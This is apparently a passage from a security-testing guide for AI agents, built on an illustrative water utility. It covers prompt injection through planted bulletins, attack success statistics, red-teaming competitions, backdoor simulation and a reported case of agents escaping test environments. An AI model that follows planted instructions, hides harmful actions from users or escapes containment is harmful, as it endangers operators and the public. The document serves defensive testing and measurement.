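This remains the right procedure for the gateway and the libraries, but for the model, the patch is the weak point. David C warns against filters that block known malicious phrases, because attackers have infinite ways to rephrase an instruction. The National Academies committee found a similar problem with trained defences, which researchers design against known attacks and which don't work against novel ones. A vendor's fix for the utility's hijacking problem can therefore stop last month's bulletin from working but not a reworded version.

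Security teams already work with flaws they cannot fix. Sinha and colleagues point to Spectre, a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors, and to the Border Gateway Protocol, an insecure system for routing internet traffic that is too widespread to replace. In both cases, the industry blocks specific exploits where it can and adds further layers of defence. Sinha and colleagues also suggest adopting the distinction that software catalogues make between a type of weakness and a particular flaw in a particular product. The utility could record "text in a bulletin can redirect the agent" as a type, log each working attack under it, and keep the type open permanently, even after closing every entry under it.

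Most lasting fixes are made outside the model. David C recommends safeguards that limit what the system can do and don't depend on a language model. He passes on a suggestion that a model handling an outsider's text should temporarily drop to that outsider's privileges. A supplier can't edit the utility's firewall, so an agent reading a supplier's bulletin shouldn't be able to either. Testers can check this rule in the ordinary way, because the software enforcing it should refuse the change every time. The drawback is that the agent can no longer act on a genuine bulletin without help, which may be largely why the utility bought it.

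Regression tests for the model have to compare rates. If testers hijack the agent in 6 of 200 attempts before an update and 2 of 200 afterwards, the drop could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 3% from a true rate of 1% at the usual 5% significance level, they would need roughly 770 attempts on each version. They should also add new attacks to the old ones and repeat a large sample of ordinary tickets, because the National Academies committee observed that performance often drops as resistance to attack improves. An update that makes the agent more cautious about bulletins might also make it more likely to block the chlorine sensor.

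### Bug bounties and coordinated disclosure

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report vulnerabilities. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. Both work best when everyone agrees on what counts as a vulnerability and someone can repair it.

Many AI failures don't fit the usual definition of a vulnerability. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes a wider category, the "flaw", for unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the design. Someone could then report that the agent misreads a certain type of ticket, even though no attacker is involved. But the category would leave out harm that an agent does while working as designed. Khlaaf criticises AI bug bounty proposals that rank harms with scoring schemes for security threats, because those schemes were not designed to measure harm to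 the outside world.

*FLARE-AI* (2026) presents a shared system for reporting flaws in AI and acknowledges that deciding what to report involves value judgements about acceptable behaviour, which others may dispute. The system is meant to help researchers, users and companies coordinate, so filing a report there doesn't fulfil a legal duty to notify a regulator.

A vulnerability report also has to reach more people than before. Sinha and colleagues describe a technique for extracting a model's training data. The people who discovered it told OpenAI, which patched it, but Google later released models with the same weakness. CSET argues that disclosures, which now go mainly to vendors, should do more to inform the users of machine-learning systems. The utility needs to know about a hijacking problem because it could remove the agent's firewall access that afternoon, even if the vendor needs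 six months to reduce the problem. CSET also wants disclosures to include a working demonstration, because defenders can't easily confirm the problem without one.

The utility could run its own bounty, but only on a copy of the agent, because paying strangers to send hostile bulletins to the live agent would endanger the water supply.

### Verdicts for each method

| Method | What it assumes | Verdict | Change needed |
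|---|---|---|---|
| Component inventory | Every part has a name and a version | Applies if changed | Add model fingerprint, standing instructions, settings and data sources |
| Vulnerability scan of the surrounding software | A known flaw sits in a known version | Applies as it is | None |
| Vulnerability scan of the model | The same | Does not apply | Attack the model instead |
| Penetration test | An exploit works every time, and success means access | Applies if changed | Count violated objectives, repeat each attack and record the settings |
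| Red-team exercise | Intrusions leave visible traces | Applies if changed | Log the agent's inputs and actions, and add AI specialists |
| Fuzzing | Failures are obvious, such as crashes | Applies if changed | Vary meaning and wording, and check logs for forbidden actions |
| Neuron coverage as proof of thorough testing | Testers can count what they have explored | Does not apply | Count attempts for each data source and action |
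| Patching the surrounding software | A patch removes the flaw | Applies as it is | None |
| Patching the model to end hijacking | The same | Does not apply | Limit the agent's permissions from outside the model |
| Regression tests | One pass is enough | Applies if changed | Compare rates, and include new attacks and ordinary work |
| Bug bounty and coordinated disclosure | Vulnerabilities have an agreed definition and an owner who can fix them | Applies if changed | Accept reports of harm without an attacker, warn users and offer a test copy |

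### Does AI need its own kind of testing?

Writing for CISA in *AI Red Teaming*, Spring and Bawa (2024) argue that AI is software and that its evaluation belongs within software testing, which has more than four decades of experience behind it. They argue that AI is not unique in being able to injure people, citing the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose faulty software led to several deaths in the 1980s. Nor is it unique in having to cope with unfamiliar situations, since the software that brakes a car on a slick road must do so too.

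Spring and Bawa apply the same reasoning to unpredictability. The fault in the Therac-25 was a race condition, in which operations sometimes run in the wrong order, and such faults are often hard to reproduce. In 2021, changing a byte or so of network traffic could give an attacker total control of a machine running the web server NGINX. They accept that AI testing needs some adaptation, but not enough to justify "a drastically different approach".

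These examples show that ordinary software can be dangerous and erratic, but engineers could find and replace the faulty code in the NGINX server. Nobody can do the same for a language model's tendency to follow instructions it should ignore. Spring and Bawa also cite Rice's theorem, which is, roughly, that no general procedure can predict how every possible program will behave. Engineers can still prove useful properties of particular programs. According to Khlaaf, this kind of formal verification doesn't transfer to machine-learning models, and neither do comprehensive testing and static analysis (examining code without running it).

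Sinha and colleagues take a position close to CISA's and defend it better. They call AI red teaming a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red teaming, but concede that AI has flaws that can't be patched and fails in ways that people don't predict and can't easily explain. They argue for combined teams because attackers will exploit a weakness whether it is in the AI or in the software around it. Secure components can also be vulnerable in combination, and the right controls can make a system secure even if its components aren't. The pump exemption in the previous section depended on this kind of interaction, between a model's bad decision and an account with too many permissions.

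They also fairly present the opposing view, that AI and software are fundamentally different. Supporters of this view want separate disclosure centres and bounty programmes for AI, and worry that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is changing quickly. Their case for separate disclosure is reasonable, since many harmful behaviours don't belong in a vulnerability database. Their case is weaker for testing a deployed agent, because two separate teams would each be likely to miss the pump exemption.

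Khlaaf's objection is mainly about what people can justifiably conclude from a test result. She would call most AI red teaming boundary or stress testing, in which testers try unusual inputs to uncover unknown failures. That is worth doing, but the name "red teaming" suggests a readiness for attack that nobody has tested. Sinha and colleagues make a compatible complaint, that AI red teams concentrate on the model and neglect realistic attackers, but they would change the practice to fit the name. Khlaaf was mostly describing attempts to get chatbots to produce harmful text. More recent hijacking tests do measure resistance to an attacker, so her description no longer covers everything that AI developers call red teaming. However, red teaming still doesn't test an organisation's readiness for attack unless the organisation's own staff take part.

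Khlaaf and CISA disagree mainly over the definition of AI red teaming. CISA's Spring and Bawa define it as third-party evaluation of an AI system's safety and security. Under that definition, an outside firm could "red-team" the utility's agent by running a benchmark, without imitating an attacker or involving any operators. Khlaaf's narrower definition is more useful to a buyer because it implies a particular kind of evidence. CISA is right that a utility shouldn't build a separate testing department for AI. The utility's existing security team can run nearly all the tests in the table, but it can't sign off the model the way it signs off a patched server.

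### What military and high-consequence testers found missing

The National Academies committee looked at tests for systems that have to work while an enemy is trying to stop them. It found that attack research tended to assume unimpeded access to the model, which a real attacker is unlikely to get in a well-protected military system. It also found that researchers measured success on benchmark datasets that don't adequately simulate operational attacks. The first finding applies less to agents, because a stranger who sends a bulletin to the illustrative utility needs no access to the model when the agent fetches the text itself. The second still applies to any vendor that offers a benchmark score as evidence about a water network.

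The committee also found that nobody understood well how attacks affect people and AI working together. That gap matters for the utility's approval rule, because no test of the model will show which harmful orders an operator would approve.

Some attacks, such as backdoors, are practically impossible to find by searching. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the training data so that the model misbehaves only when it encounters a secret trigger, and there are too many possible triggers to test them all. For backdoors meant to degrade a system's overall performance, the committee recommends that testers simulate the backdoor by making the model fail on purpose, then check that a separate monitor catches the failure. The utility can do something similar without knowing anything about backdoors, by replacing the model in a test copy of the system with a simple script that issues bad commands.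 This test doesn't measure how likely a backdoor is, but it does show whether anyone would notice one at work.

Smith and colleagues at Sandia saw the lack of test procedures for machine learning as a significant source of risk in high-consequence systems. Much of the difficulty is that assessors typically receive documentation and the finished system, after the decisions that shaped the model have been made. In the Sandia scheme, an item is "critical" if assessors can't satisfactorily complete a stage without it. Training data is critical for judging the model's performance and its resistance to attack, but low priority for checking the supporting infrastructure.

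Taken literally, this would rule out a satisfactory assessment of almost any commercial language model, because vendors rarely hand over their training data. That seems about right for backdoors, but it is too strict for hijacking, since testers can count successful attacks on a model they know nothing about. Smith and colleagues ask assessors to state in the final report what they couldn't examine and what risk that leaves. This part of the report will probably be long for a utility that rents its model. They also want the assessors to be independent of the developers and protected from retaliation. Independence is hard to arrange at a small utility, where the person who installed the agent may be the only one who understands it.

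### Testing without interrupting the water supply

Testing a live network can damage it. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) warn that even a large scan, a common first step, can degrade critical services much as a deliberate flood of traffic would. Other common techniques can delete or expose data. The researchers had ten professionals and several AI agents attack a university's live network of about 8,000 machines, under rules that prohibited destructive actions. A researcher watched the agents at all times and could stop them, while a member of the IT staff monitored the network for trouble. No agent strayed outside the agreed scope.

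These are sensible precautions, but an hour without water would harm a hospital more than an hour without a file server would harm a university. An observer also can't take back a command once a pump has started. The utility should run its hostile tests on a test range, a separate copy of the network with simulated pumps and tanks. Smith and colleagues suggest packaging a copy of the system in software containers, so that assessors can alter it without damaging the original.

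The range also has to keep the agent inside. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases of AI agents escaping test environments and reaching outside systems. The utility's test copy should therefore have no route to the real network and no working passwords for it.

A safe copy is also inaccurate, and Lin and colleagues show how misleading that can be. They ran the same model, GPT-5, in two agent frameworks. On Cybench, a set of self-contained hacking puzzles, the two scored 48.6% and 45.9%, a gap the researchers attributed to chance. On the university network, one framework beat half of the ten professionals and the other finished behind all of them. The better framework was designed to plan and keep track of long jobs, which hardly matters when the target is a single machine. Each framework made only one scored run with GPT-5 on the live network,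 so the exact rankings are uncertain, but the Cybench scores gave almost no indication of the difference.

At the utility, tests on the range could overstate or understate the risk. If nobody watches the alarms on the range, attacks will appear to go unnoticed for longer than they really would. If the range lacks a forgotten supplier connection that exists on the real network, the testers can't find a route that an attacker might use. Operators who know they are in an exercise will probably read the agent's proposals more carefully than they do on a normal night shift.

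The utility can reduce the bias by loading copies of real tickets and alarms into the range, including badly written ones. It can also check permissions on the live network by reading configuration files, which disturbs nothing. It can then run the same harmless attack on the range and the live network, such as planting a bulletin that contains an instruction for the agent to change the label on an unused firewall rule. If the attack works in 10% of attempts on the range and 20% on the live network, tests on the range probably underestimate how often dangerous attacks succeed as well. The utility should make the live attempts during a maintenance window, while staff run the pumps by hand.

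## Measuring how often attacks succeed

Testers have to attack the example utility's agent many times to find out whether it stays within the 1% limit on hijacks. The share of attempts that succeed is the attack success rate, which applies only to the stated attacks, tasks and number of tries.

The test conditions matter as much as the percentage. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published hijack rates of 0.4%, 2.68% and 90.93% for Claude Opus 5 in a single system card (a developer's account of how it tested a model). The lowest rate comes from a fixed collection of attacks, while the others come from two automated attackers, one much stronger than the other.

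### One try and many tries

Suppose that each try succeeds with probability p and that the tries are independent. The probability of at least one success in k tries is then:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 0.5%, an attacker needs 139 tries for an even chance of success and 598 for a 95% chance. That isn't many for someone who controls a supplier's mailing system. But each failure gives the defenders something to notice, so the number of tries an attacker gets depends partly on the utility's logging. Turning the rate into a yearly risk also requires an estimate of the number of tries.

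The formula gives the wrong answer when some tasks are harder than others. In CAISI's experiment with five malicious tasks, the average success rate was 57% with one try and 80% with 25. If every try had an independent 57% chance, 25 failures in a row would happen about once in 1.5 billion cases, so the success rate with 25 tries would have been practically 100%. Some tasks must have been much harder than others. For example, hypothetical one-try rates of 90%, 90%, 70%, 35% and 0% average 57%. After 25 tries, four of those tasks would be at almost 100% and the last would still be at 0%, for an average of 80%.

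Results from 2026 show the same pattern. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards. Attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on one try and 78.6% within 200 tries. If each try had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the success rate would have passed 99% within 25 tries. Anthropic's later system card used 14 scenarios for this kind of test, and 78.6% is 11 out of 14, so all 200 tries probably failed in three scenarios.

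Suppose one agent has a 0.5% hijack rate in every scenario, while another has a 1% rate in half of its scenarios and can't be hijacked in the rest. Both average 0.5%. An attacker who picks one scenario at random and tries it 598 times has a 95% chance of hijacking the first agent but only a 50% chance of hijacking the second. Testers therefore need to repeat each scenario and report its results separately, because they can't calculate the many-try rate from the one-try average.

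Reporting results separately for each scenario also shows whether attacks succeed least often where they would do the most damage. CAISI's attacks had a low success rate on the most damaging of its five tasks, but CAISI warned that this was no reason to ignore that task.

### What to report with the rate

The report should give enough detail for another team to repeat the test. The table shows what the utility's testers might write. A scenario here is one ordinary task paired with one planted bulletin.

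| Item | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| What counts as success | The agent changes a firewall or router setting that no valid ticket asked for |
| Attacks | 50 bulletins that two testers wrote for this agent |
| Ordinary tasks | 50 fault reports and supplier-access requests from last year's tickets |
| Attacker's knowledge | Knows the agent's tools and the usual format of a bulletin, but not its standing instructions |
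| Attacker's budget | Ten working days and 300 practice attempts, using other tickets |
| Tries | 20 fresh runs of each scenario |
| System settings | Model version, standing instructions, permissions, reasoning switched on, all filters active |
| Judge | A script that compares the firewall and router logs with the tickets |
| Result | 5 successes in 1,000 runs, with a list of the scenarios in which they occurred |

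The one-try rate in this example is 0.5%. The 20-try rate depends on where the five successes occurred. If they were all in one scenario, testers hijacked the agent in 2% of scenarios within 20 tries. If they were in five different scenarios, the rate is 10%.

The utility counts an attack as successful only if a planted bulletin causes an unauthorised change. Testers separately measure the unsafe action rate, which is the share of runs that end in a forbidden action for any reason.

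Test settings can be wrong without anyone noticing. Anthropic disclosed that some runs in its previous system cards were labelled "without thinking" even though the models had been thinking (writing out their reasoning before acting). The default in Anthropic's interface had changed, and Gray Swan, the company running the tests, hadn't set the option explicitly. In one of the corrected tests, attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 19.47% of the time with thinking and 40.30% without it.

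The type of task can matter even more. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. A vendor could truthfully advertise that 0% attack success rate, but the 17.8% rate from the graphical interface would be more relevant to a customer whose agent clicks through web pages.

### Attacks built for the system

An adaptive attack is one developed against the particular system under test. An experiment that CAISI published in January 2025 shows why this matters. Its staff used AgentDojo, a public testing framework from researchers at ETH Zurich in which an agent encounters a planted instruction while working on an ordinary task. The agent ran on a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the better models at resisting such instructions. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time.

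CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks using a random subset of AgentDojo's simulated office tasks, and tested them on tasks they had set aside. The best attack succeeded 81% of the time on those tasks, which showed that it didn't depend on details of the tasks used to develop it. The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the target's business.

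The 2024 model is obsolete, so the 81% is not a sound estimate for a current one. The method is still useful. The model resisted old attacks much better than its predecessor had, so a buyer who relied on those attacks would have seen a real improvement without learning how weak the model was against new ones.

The utility's testers should therefore spend an agreed amount of time developing attacks on its own agent, then count successes on tickets they haven't used for practice. They should report how much time and how many practice attempts they had, because a low success rate after an afternoon's work is weaker evidence that the agent resists attacks than the same rate after a month.

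### A competition with 464 attackers

One way to get new attacks is to pay people to invent them. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends competitions for this because human participants adapt to a target much as real attackers do.

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), Dziemian, Lin and colleagues report on a competition run by Gray Swan with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios, such as an agent sorting email or reviewing code. Of these attempts, 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

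These rates depend heavily on which attempts are counted. Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 of their attempts. Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by all attempts. Dividing by submissions would have given an overall rate of about 13%.

In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but met the other conditions in only about half of those cases. For Opus 4.5 the share was less than a quarter, so its rate of harmful actions was probably about four times its 0.5% attack success rate. The utility should care about the larger number, because losing the link to a storage tank is harmful even if the agent's honest report lets operators restore it sooner.

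The 0.5% success rate is also an average over very different scenarios. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 and hijacked it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable and received an equal share of attempts, they would have hijacked it in about 30. The attempts weren't evenly spread, which may explain part of the gap.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to single-turn attacks, but "upper bound" seems too strong. There are good reasons to expect lower rates in practice. The attackers could read the conversation up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, and the organisers asked vendors to switch off filters outside the model. However, the rates average novices and experts together, and a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate effect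 on the results. A well-funded team working for months on one utility could do better than the average entrant. Dziemian and colleagues also caution against treating the absolute rates as measures of security in real deployments.

Dziemian and colleagues then selected 2,679 successful attacks and tried them on all the models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, succeeded 0% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers suggest that to get past strong safety training, an attack has to exploit a more fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions, and that other models share this weakness.

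Because this transfer is one-way, utility staff who practise on a free model to save money might find that none of their attacks work on the vendor's stronger model. They would then have learned very little about it. Attacks developed on a robust model are a more serious test of a weaker one, although 44 attacks are a small sample.

Repeating a successful attack on the same model didn't always work either, though for the more robust models it worked at least half the time. Some of the original successes were therefore partly luck, but an attacker who has found one working bulletin can expect to succeed again much more easily. The 139-try calculation applies only to an attacker who learns nothing from previous tries.

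### Automated attackers and newer models

Gray Swan turned attacks from its competitions into a fixed test, which Anthropic used for its September system card. The test contained 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models. Claude Fable 5.1 followed a planted instruction in 0.1% of single tries, and an attacker succeeded within 15 tries 1.0% of the time. The figures for Opus 5 were 0.4% and 4.8%.

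Anthropic warns that fixed tests can give "a false sense of security", so it also reports results from Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. Shade uses search and trial and error to learn which attacks work. In the coding tests, it made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan later built a stronger version, trained for longer on a wider variety of attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, with thinking switched on. The last column gives the results with Anthropic's detection layer, which inspects incoming material for planted instructions before the model acts on it.

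| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |

The stronger attacker changed the ranking as well as the rates. The earlier attacker hijacked Opus 5 much less often than Fable 5.1, but the stronger one hijacked Opus 5 more often than any other model. With detection switched on, Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate of the four. A utility choosing between these models could reach a different decision depending on which of these results its vendor showed it.

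The rates for Fable 5.1 cover two models. Anthropic's filter for hacking-related requests passes suspicious ones to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered about 64% of the requests in the stronger attacker's test. All the successful attacks were on the older model, and none worked in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Those requests may have been easier to resist because the filter had already removed the ones it found suspicious, and the test doesn't show how Fable 5.1 would have handled the others. The overall rate is the right one for a customer who gets the same filter and the same fallback model.

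Anthropic describes the stronger attacker as a stress test, not a forecast. Shade had practised on the same scenarios used in the test and could make 200 attempts at each, while real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and risk detection every time they try. These differences are a good reason not to treat 90.93% as the utility's hijack rate. But an attacker can rent the same commercial model and practise in private, where the utility won't see the failed attempts. The former contractor in the utility's threat model also knows what its tickets look like. In the earlier test, Gray Swan trained Shade on older Claude models and used it unchanged on the new ones, so an attacker who practises on the current model could have an advantage that Shade lacked.

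Figures like these also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November, about two months after the system card. If the utility's vendor switches to the new model, the September figures will serve only as background, and the utility will need to test its agent again.

### How many trials are enough

A tester who sees no successes in 300 independent tries can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the true success rate is below about 1%. This limit is approximately three divided by the number of tries. The approximation works only when there are no successes.

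The illustrative test had five successes in 1,000 runs, an observed rate of 0.5%. The simplest textbook method gives a 95% interval of 0.06% to 0.94%, which would put the agent just inside the utility's 1% limit. That method is unreliable when successes are rare. The Wilson interval is better, and its formula is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is 0.21% to 1.2%, so the true rate could be above the limit.

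Even this range is too narrow, because the 1,000 runs weren't independent. Testers ran each of 50 scenarios 20 times, and a bulletin that works once is more likely to work again. Statisticians call this clustering. Its effect depends on how strongly the runs of one scenario resemble one another, measured by a correlation between 0 (no more than runs of different scenarios) and 1 (every run gives the same result). If the correlation is 0.3, the effective number of trials is:

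1,000 ÷ [1 + (20 − 1) × 0.3] ≈ 149

With 149 trials, the Wilson interval is roughly 0.07% to 3.4%, so the true rate could be far below the utility's limit or more than three times that limit.

Five successes are too few to estimate the correlation, so testers have to use a value from other tests. One source is Anthropic's browser tests, which had ten attempts in each of 110 environments. Fable 5.1 without safeguards failed 29 times. If the failures had been independent, they would have been spread over about 26 environments, but they occurred in only ten. This implies a correlation of roughly 0.2 or higher, so 0.3 isn't too pessimistic.

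Testers need more scenarios, not more repetitions of the same ones. With 50 scenarios and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of trials can never exceed about 167, however many times they run each scenario. If they again observed a rate of 0.5%, they would need about 1,530 scenarios, each run once, to bring the upper end of the interval down to 1%. Writing that many bulletins by hand would be laborious. A language model could produce variations, but near-copies tend to succeed or fail together, so they don't count as separate scenarios.

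Clustering can also come from the people who write the attacks. In the competition, Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios. Four of the families each came from a single participant. If two testers write all the utility's bulletins, the bulletins will probably be similar in some ways, and the formula above doesn't account for that.

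The same reasoning applies to perfect scores. Anthropic recorded no successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in those 110 environments with the full set of browser safeguards on. If the 1,100 attempts were independent, the true rate would be below about 0.3%. If the ten attempts in each environment always gave the same result, the limit would be about 2.7%. The right limit is presumably between the two. The result is still good, since the same model failed 29 times without the safeguards.

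Small differences between models deserve similar caution. In 14 graphical-interface scenarios, Fable 5.1 failed twice in 2,800 attempts and Opus 5 failed five times. Anthropic rightly treats the difference as noise. All five of Opus 5's failures were in one scenario, while Fable 5.1 failed in two, so Fable 5.1 did slightly worse when measured by the number of scenarios with a failure.

### Who decides that an attack succeeded

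A judge has to classify each attempt as a success or a failure. For the illustrative agent, a script can check the router log for changes without a matching ticket. A script is the best kind of judge because it applies the same rule every time. But some outcomes need interpretation, such as whether the agent's summary misled an operator. In the competition, Dziemian and colleagues used programs to check the agents' actions and a language model to score their replies from 0 to 10. An attack passed only if the agent's reply scored above 7 on every criterion. They based this threshold on earlier competitions and didn't adjust it to the new data.

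A judge can make two kinds of error. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that it recognises, and specificity is the share of real failures that it correctly rejects. Suppose the utility uses a language model with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and it reports that 4% of attacks succeeded. The judge wrongly counts 2% of failures as successes, so the corrected rate is:

(4% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%) ≈ 2.3%

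In 1,000 runs, the judge would flag 40 as successes, but only about 20 of those would be real. It would also miss two or three real successes.

The correction is sensitive to small errors in the estimate of the judge's accuracy. If the judge's specificity were 97% instead of 98%, the corrected rate would fall by half, to 1.1%. The problem gets worse as successful attacks become rarer. With a true rate of 0.5%, the original judge would report about 2.4%, and most of its reported successes would be false alarms. The sensible remedy is to have a person read every flagged run, only about 24 transcripts out of 1,000, and a sample of the rest to look for successes that the judge missed.

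Judge errors can make two equally vulnerable systems appear to differ. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe a hypothetical judge that is 80% accurate on each of two systems. The true attack success rate is 50% for both, but the judge's results average 46% for one and 60% for the other because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each system's output. They also cite a real case in which two judges often misclassified safe responses from Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely did so for other models. They recommend that researchers check the judge separately for each system and each type of attack. The utility would therefore need to recheck the judge whenever the vendor changes the model, because the new model may phrase its summaries differently.

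### Comparing rates from different tests

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions drawn from them. Their examples involve jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get a model to comply with a harmful request, but the problems they describe also affect hijacking tests. They argue that two rates are comparable only if both estimate the same kind of quantity and each test measures it accurately.

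Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a study in which Huang and colleagues reported an 89% success rate for a new jailbreaking method and 31% for an established one. Huang and colleagues generated 392 responses to each request with the new method and selected the most promising, but generated only one with the old method. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the extra tries could account for much of the gap. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to judging two medical treatments by survival after two years for one and three years for the other.

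They also tested how much an attacker can achieve by repetition alone. They sent the same 160 requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, without any jailbreaking technique, on a setting that made its responses vary widely. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 jailbreaking methods had reached 88% on that model. The two teams used different judges, so the gap isn't exact, but the jailbreaking methods may have added little beyond repetition. The utility's testers can run the same check by resending a plain bulletin as many times as they try their cleverest one.

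Some of the requests in Chu and colleagues' set weren't harmful. One asked how the creators of adult content manage their online presence. Answering it isn't dangerous, but the test counts an answer as a successful attack. A hijacking test has the same fault if it counts every trace of a planted instruction as a success, including a harmless sentence that the agent copies into its summary.

The same model can have different attack success rates depending on which attacks are counted. When Dziemian and colleagues reused selected attacks from their competition, the success rate rose from 0.5% to 2.5% on Opus 4.5 and from 8.5% to 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates rose because the later test used only attacks that had already worked on some model, while the competition rates included all of the participants' failed attempts. The similarity between Opus 4.5's 0.5% in the competition and Opus 5's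 0.4% on the fixed test therefore does not show that Anthropic made almost no progress.

Comparisons are more convincing when one team runs the same attacks on every model. On the fixed test, Gray Swan found that attackers succeeded within 15 tries 1.0% of the time on Fable 5.1 and 9.2% of the time on Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The conditions weren't identical. The Claude models ran with Anthropic's standard filters, and Anthropic understands that the others ran on their public services, which may have had extra safeguards. Anthropic also left out models that participants had attacked in the competitions, since attacks tailored to a model make it look worse. These details are unlikely to explain a gap between 1% and 24%, though they might matter for a gap between 1.0% and 1.5%.

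The utility will usually learn most from comparing two versions of its own agent, such as one that can edit the firewall on its own and one that can't. Testers can use the same tickets, number of tries and judge for both versions, and spend the same amount of time developing new attacks on each.

Sometimes the utility doesn't need a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that red teaming can also serve as an "existence proof" by showing that a certain failure can happen. If a tester finds a bulletin that reliably makes the agent open the plant network to outside traffic, the utility should remove that permission without waiting for the other 999 runs.

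## Measuring what happens after a failure or a successful attack

An attack success rate counts a harmless hijack the same as a disastrous one, as CAISI's average across five malicious tasks did. The harm from a hijack depends on what the agent can change, how soon someone stops it and how well the operators can run the plant without it. The harm from an honest mistake depends on the same things, so an assessor can use many of the same measures for both.

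### Who bears the harm

The same hijack can be trivial for one party and disastrous for another. In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called StakeBench to study this in online shopping. They planted instructions in a simulated shop's reviews, ratings and product details, all of which ordinary reviewers and sellers can write. Two browser agents, each running on either GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, shopped there on a user's behalf. The attacks aimed to harm the user (e.g. by leaking personal information), a seller (e.g. by cancelling orders) or the shop's platform (e.g. by trapping the agent in a loop).

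For each run, the researchers recorded whether the attack achieved its aim and whether it disrupted the user's task. Attacks on users succeeded about 50% of the time but disrupted the task in only about 19% of runs. Attacks on sellers succeeded 57% to 60% of the time, depending on the agent, and disrupted the task in 35% to 39% of runs. A language model judged the results and agreed with human annotators about 90% of the time, so the difference in disruption between the two kinds of attack is more trustworthy than the smaller difference in success.

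A user who checks only that the right product arrived could easily miss a successful attack. Wang and colleagues call this "stealthy parasitism". At the utility, an example would be an agent that fixes the fault in its ticket but also opens a firewall path for an attacker. Sometimes the attack fails but the agent still abandons its task. The attack success rate then counts this as a failed attack, even though the fault remains unfixed.

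The study compared different attacks on different victims, so it doesn't show that sellers are inherently easier to harm. The researchers also labelled every attack on a user or seller as harming the platform, because leaking a user's address, for instance, also breaches the platform's access rules. Their finding that one hijack typically harms several parties therefore partly reflects how they defined harm.

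It is useful for a utility to count other parties' losses as well as its own. If the agent cuts the tank links, the utility might pay for a few hours of overtime, while a hospital loses its water and the supplier whose mailing system the attacker used loses a contract. An assessor who counted only the utility's costs would call this a minor incident.

### Forbidden actions and the routes to them

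Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, proposes several metrics for agent security. Two of them use the log of an agent's actions and a written policy on what it may do:

unsafe action rate = scenarios with a forbidden action ÷ all scenarios

policy adherence rate = actions that comply with the policy ÷ all actions

Suppose testers run 200 scenarios, the example agent takes 20 actions in each, and six scenarios contain one forbidden action each. The unsafe action rate is 3% per scenario, while the policy adherence rate is 99.85% per action. Both figures describe the same six mistakes, and a vendor would probably advertise the second. Dehghantanha notes that the two rates add up to roughly 100% only when each scenario involves a single action.

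The unsafe action rate also depends on the mixture of scenarios. If the testers added 800 easy tickets that the agent handled correctly, the rate would drop from 3% to 0.6% without any change to the agent, so they should report ordinary and hostile scenarios separately. More seriously, both rates miss any action that nobody thought to forbid. For example, when the agent exempted a pump from the approval check, this would have counted as compliant unless the policy protected the gateway's settings.

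Privilege-escalation distance is the smallest number of steps between any input an outsider can influence and any privileged action. A longer distance is supposed to mean more barriers. The assessor uses the inventory and permission lists to map the system, draws an arrow wherever one part can influence another, and counts the arrows on the shortest route. At the utility, the route from the bulletin through the agent to the router has two steps. The route to a plant controller has three because it also passes through an operator.

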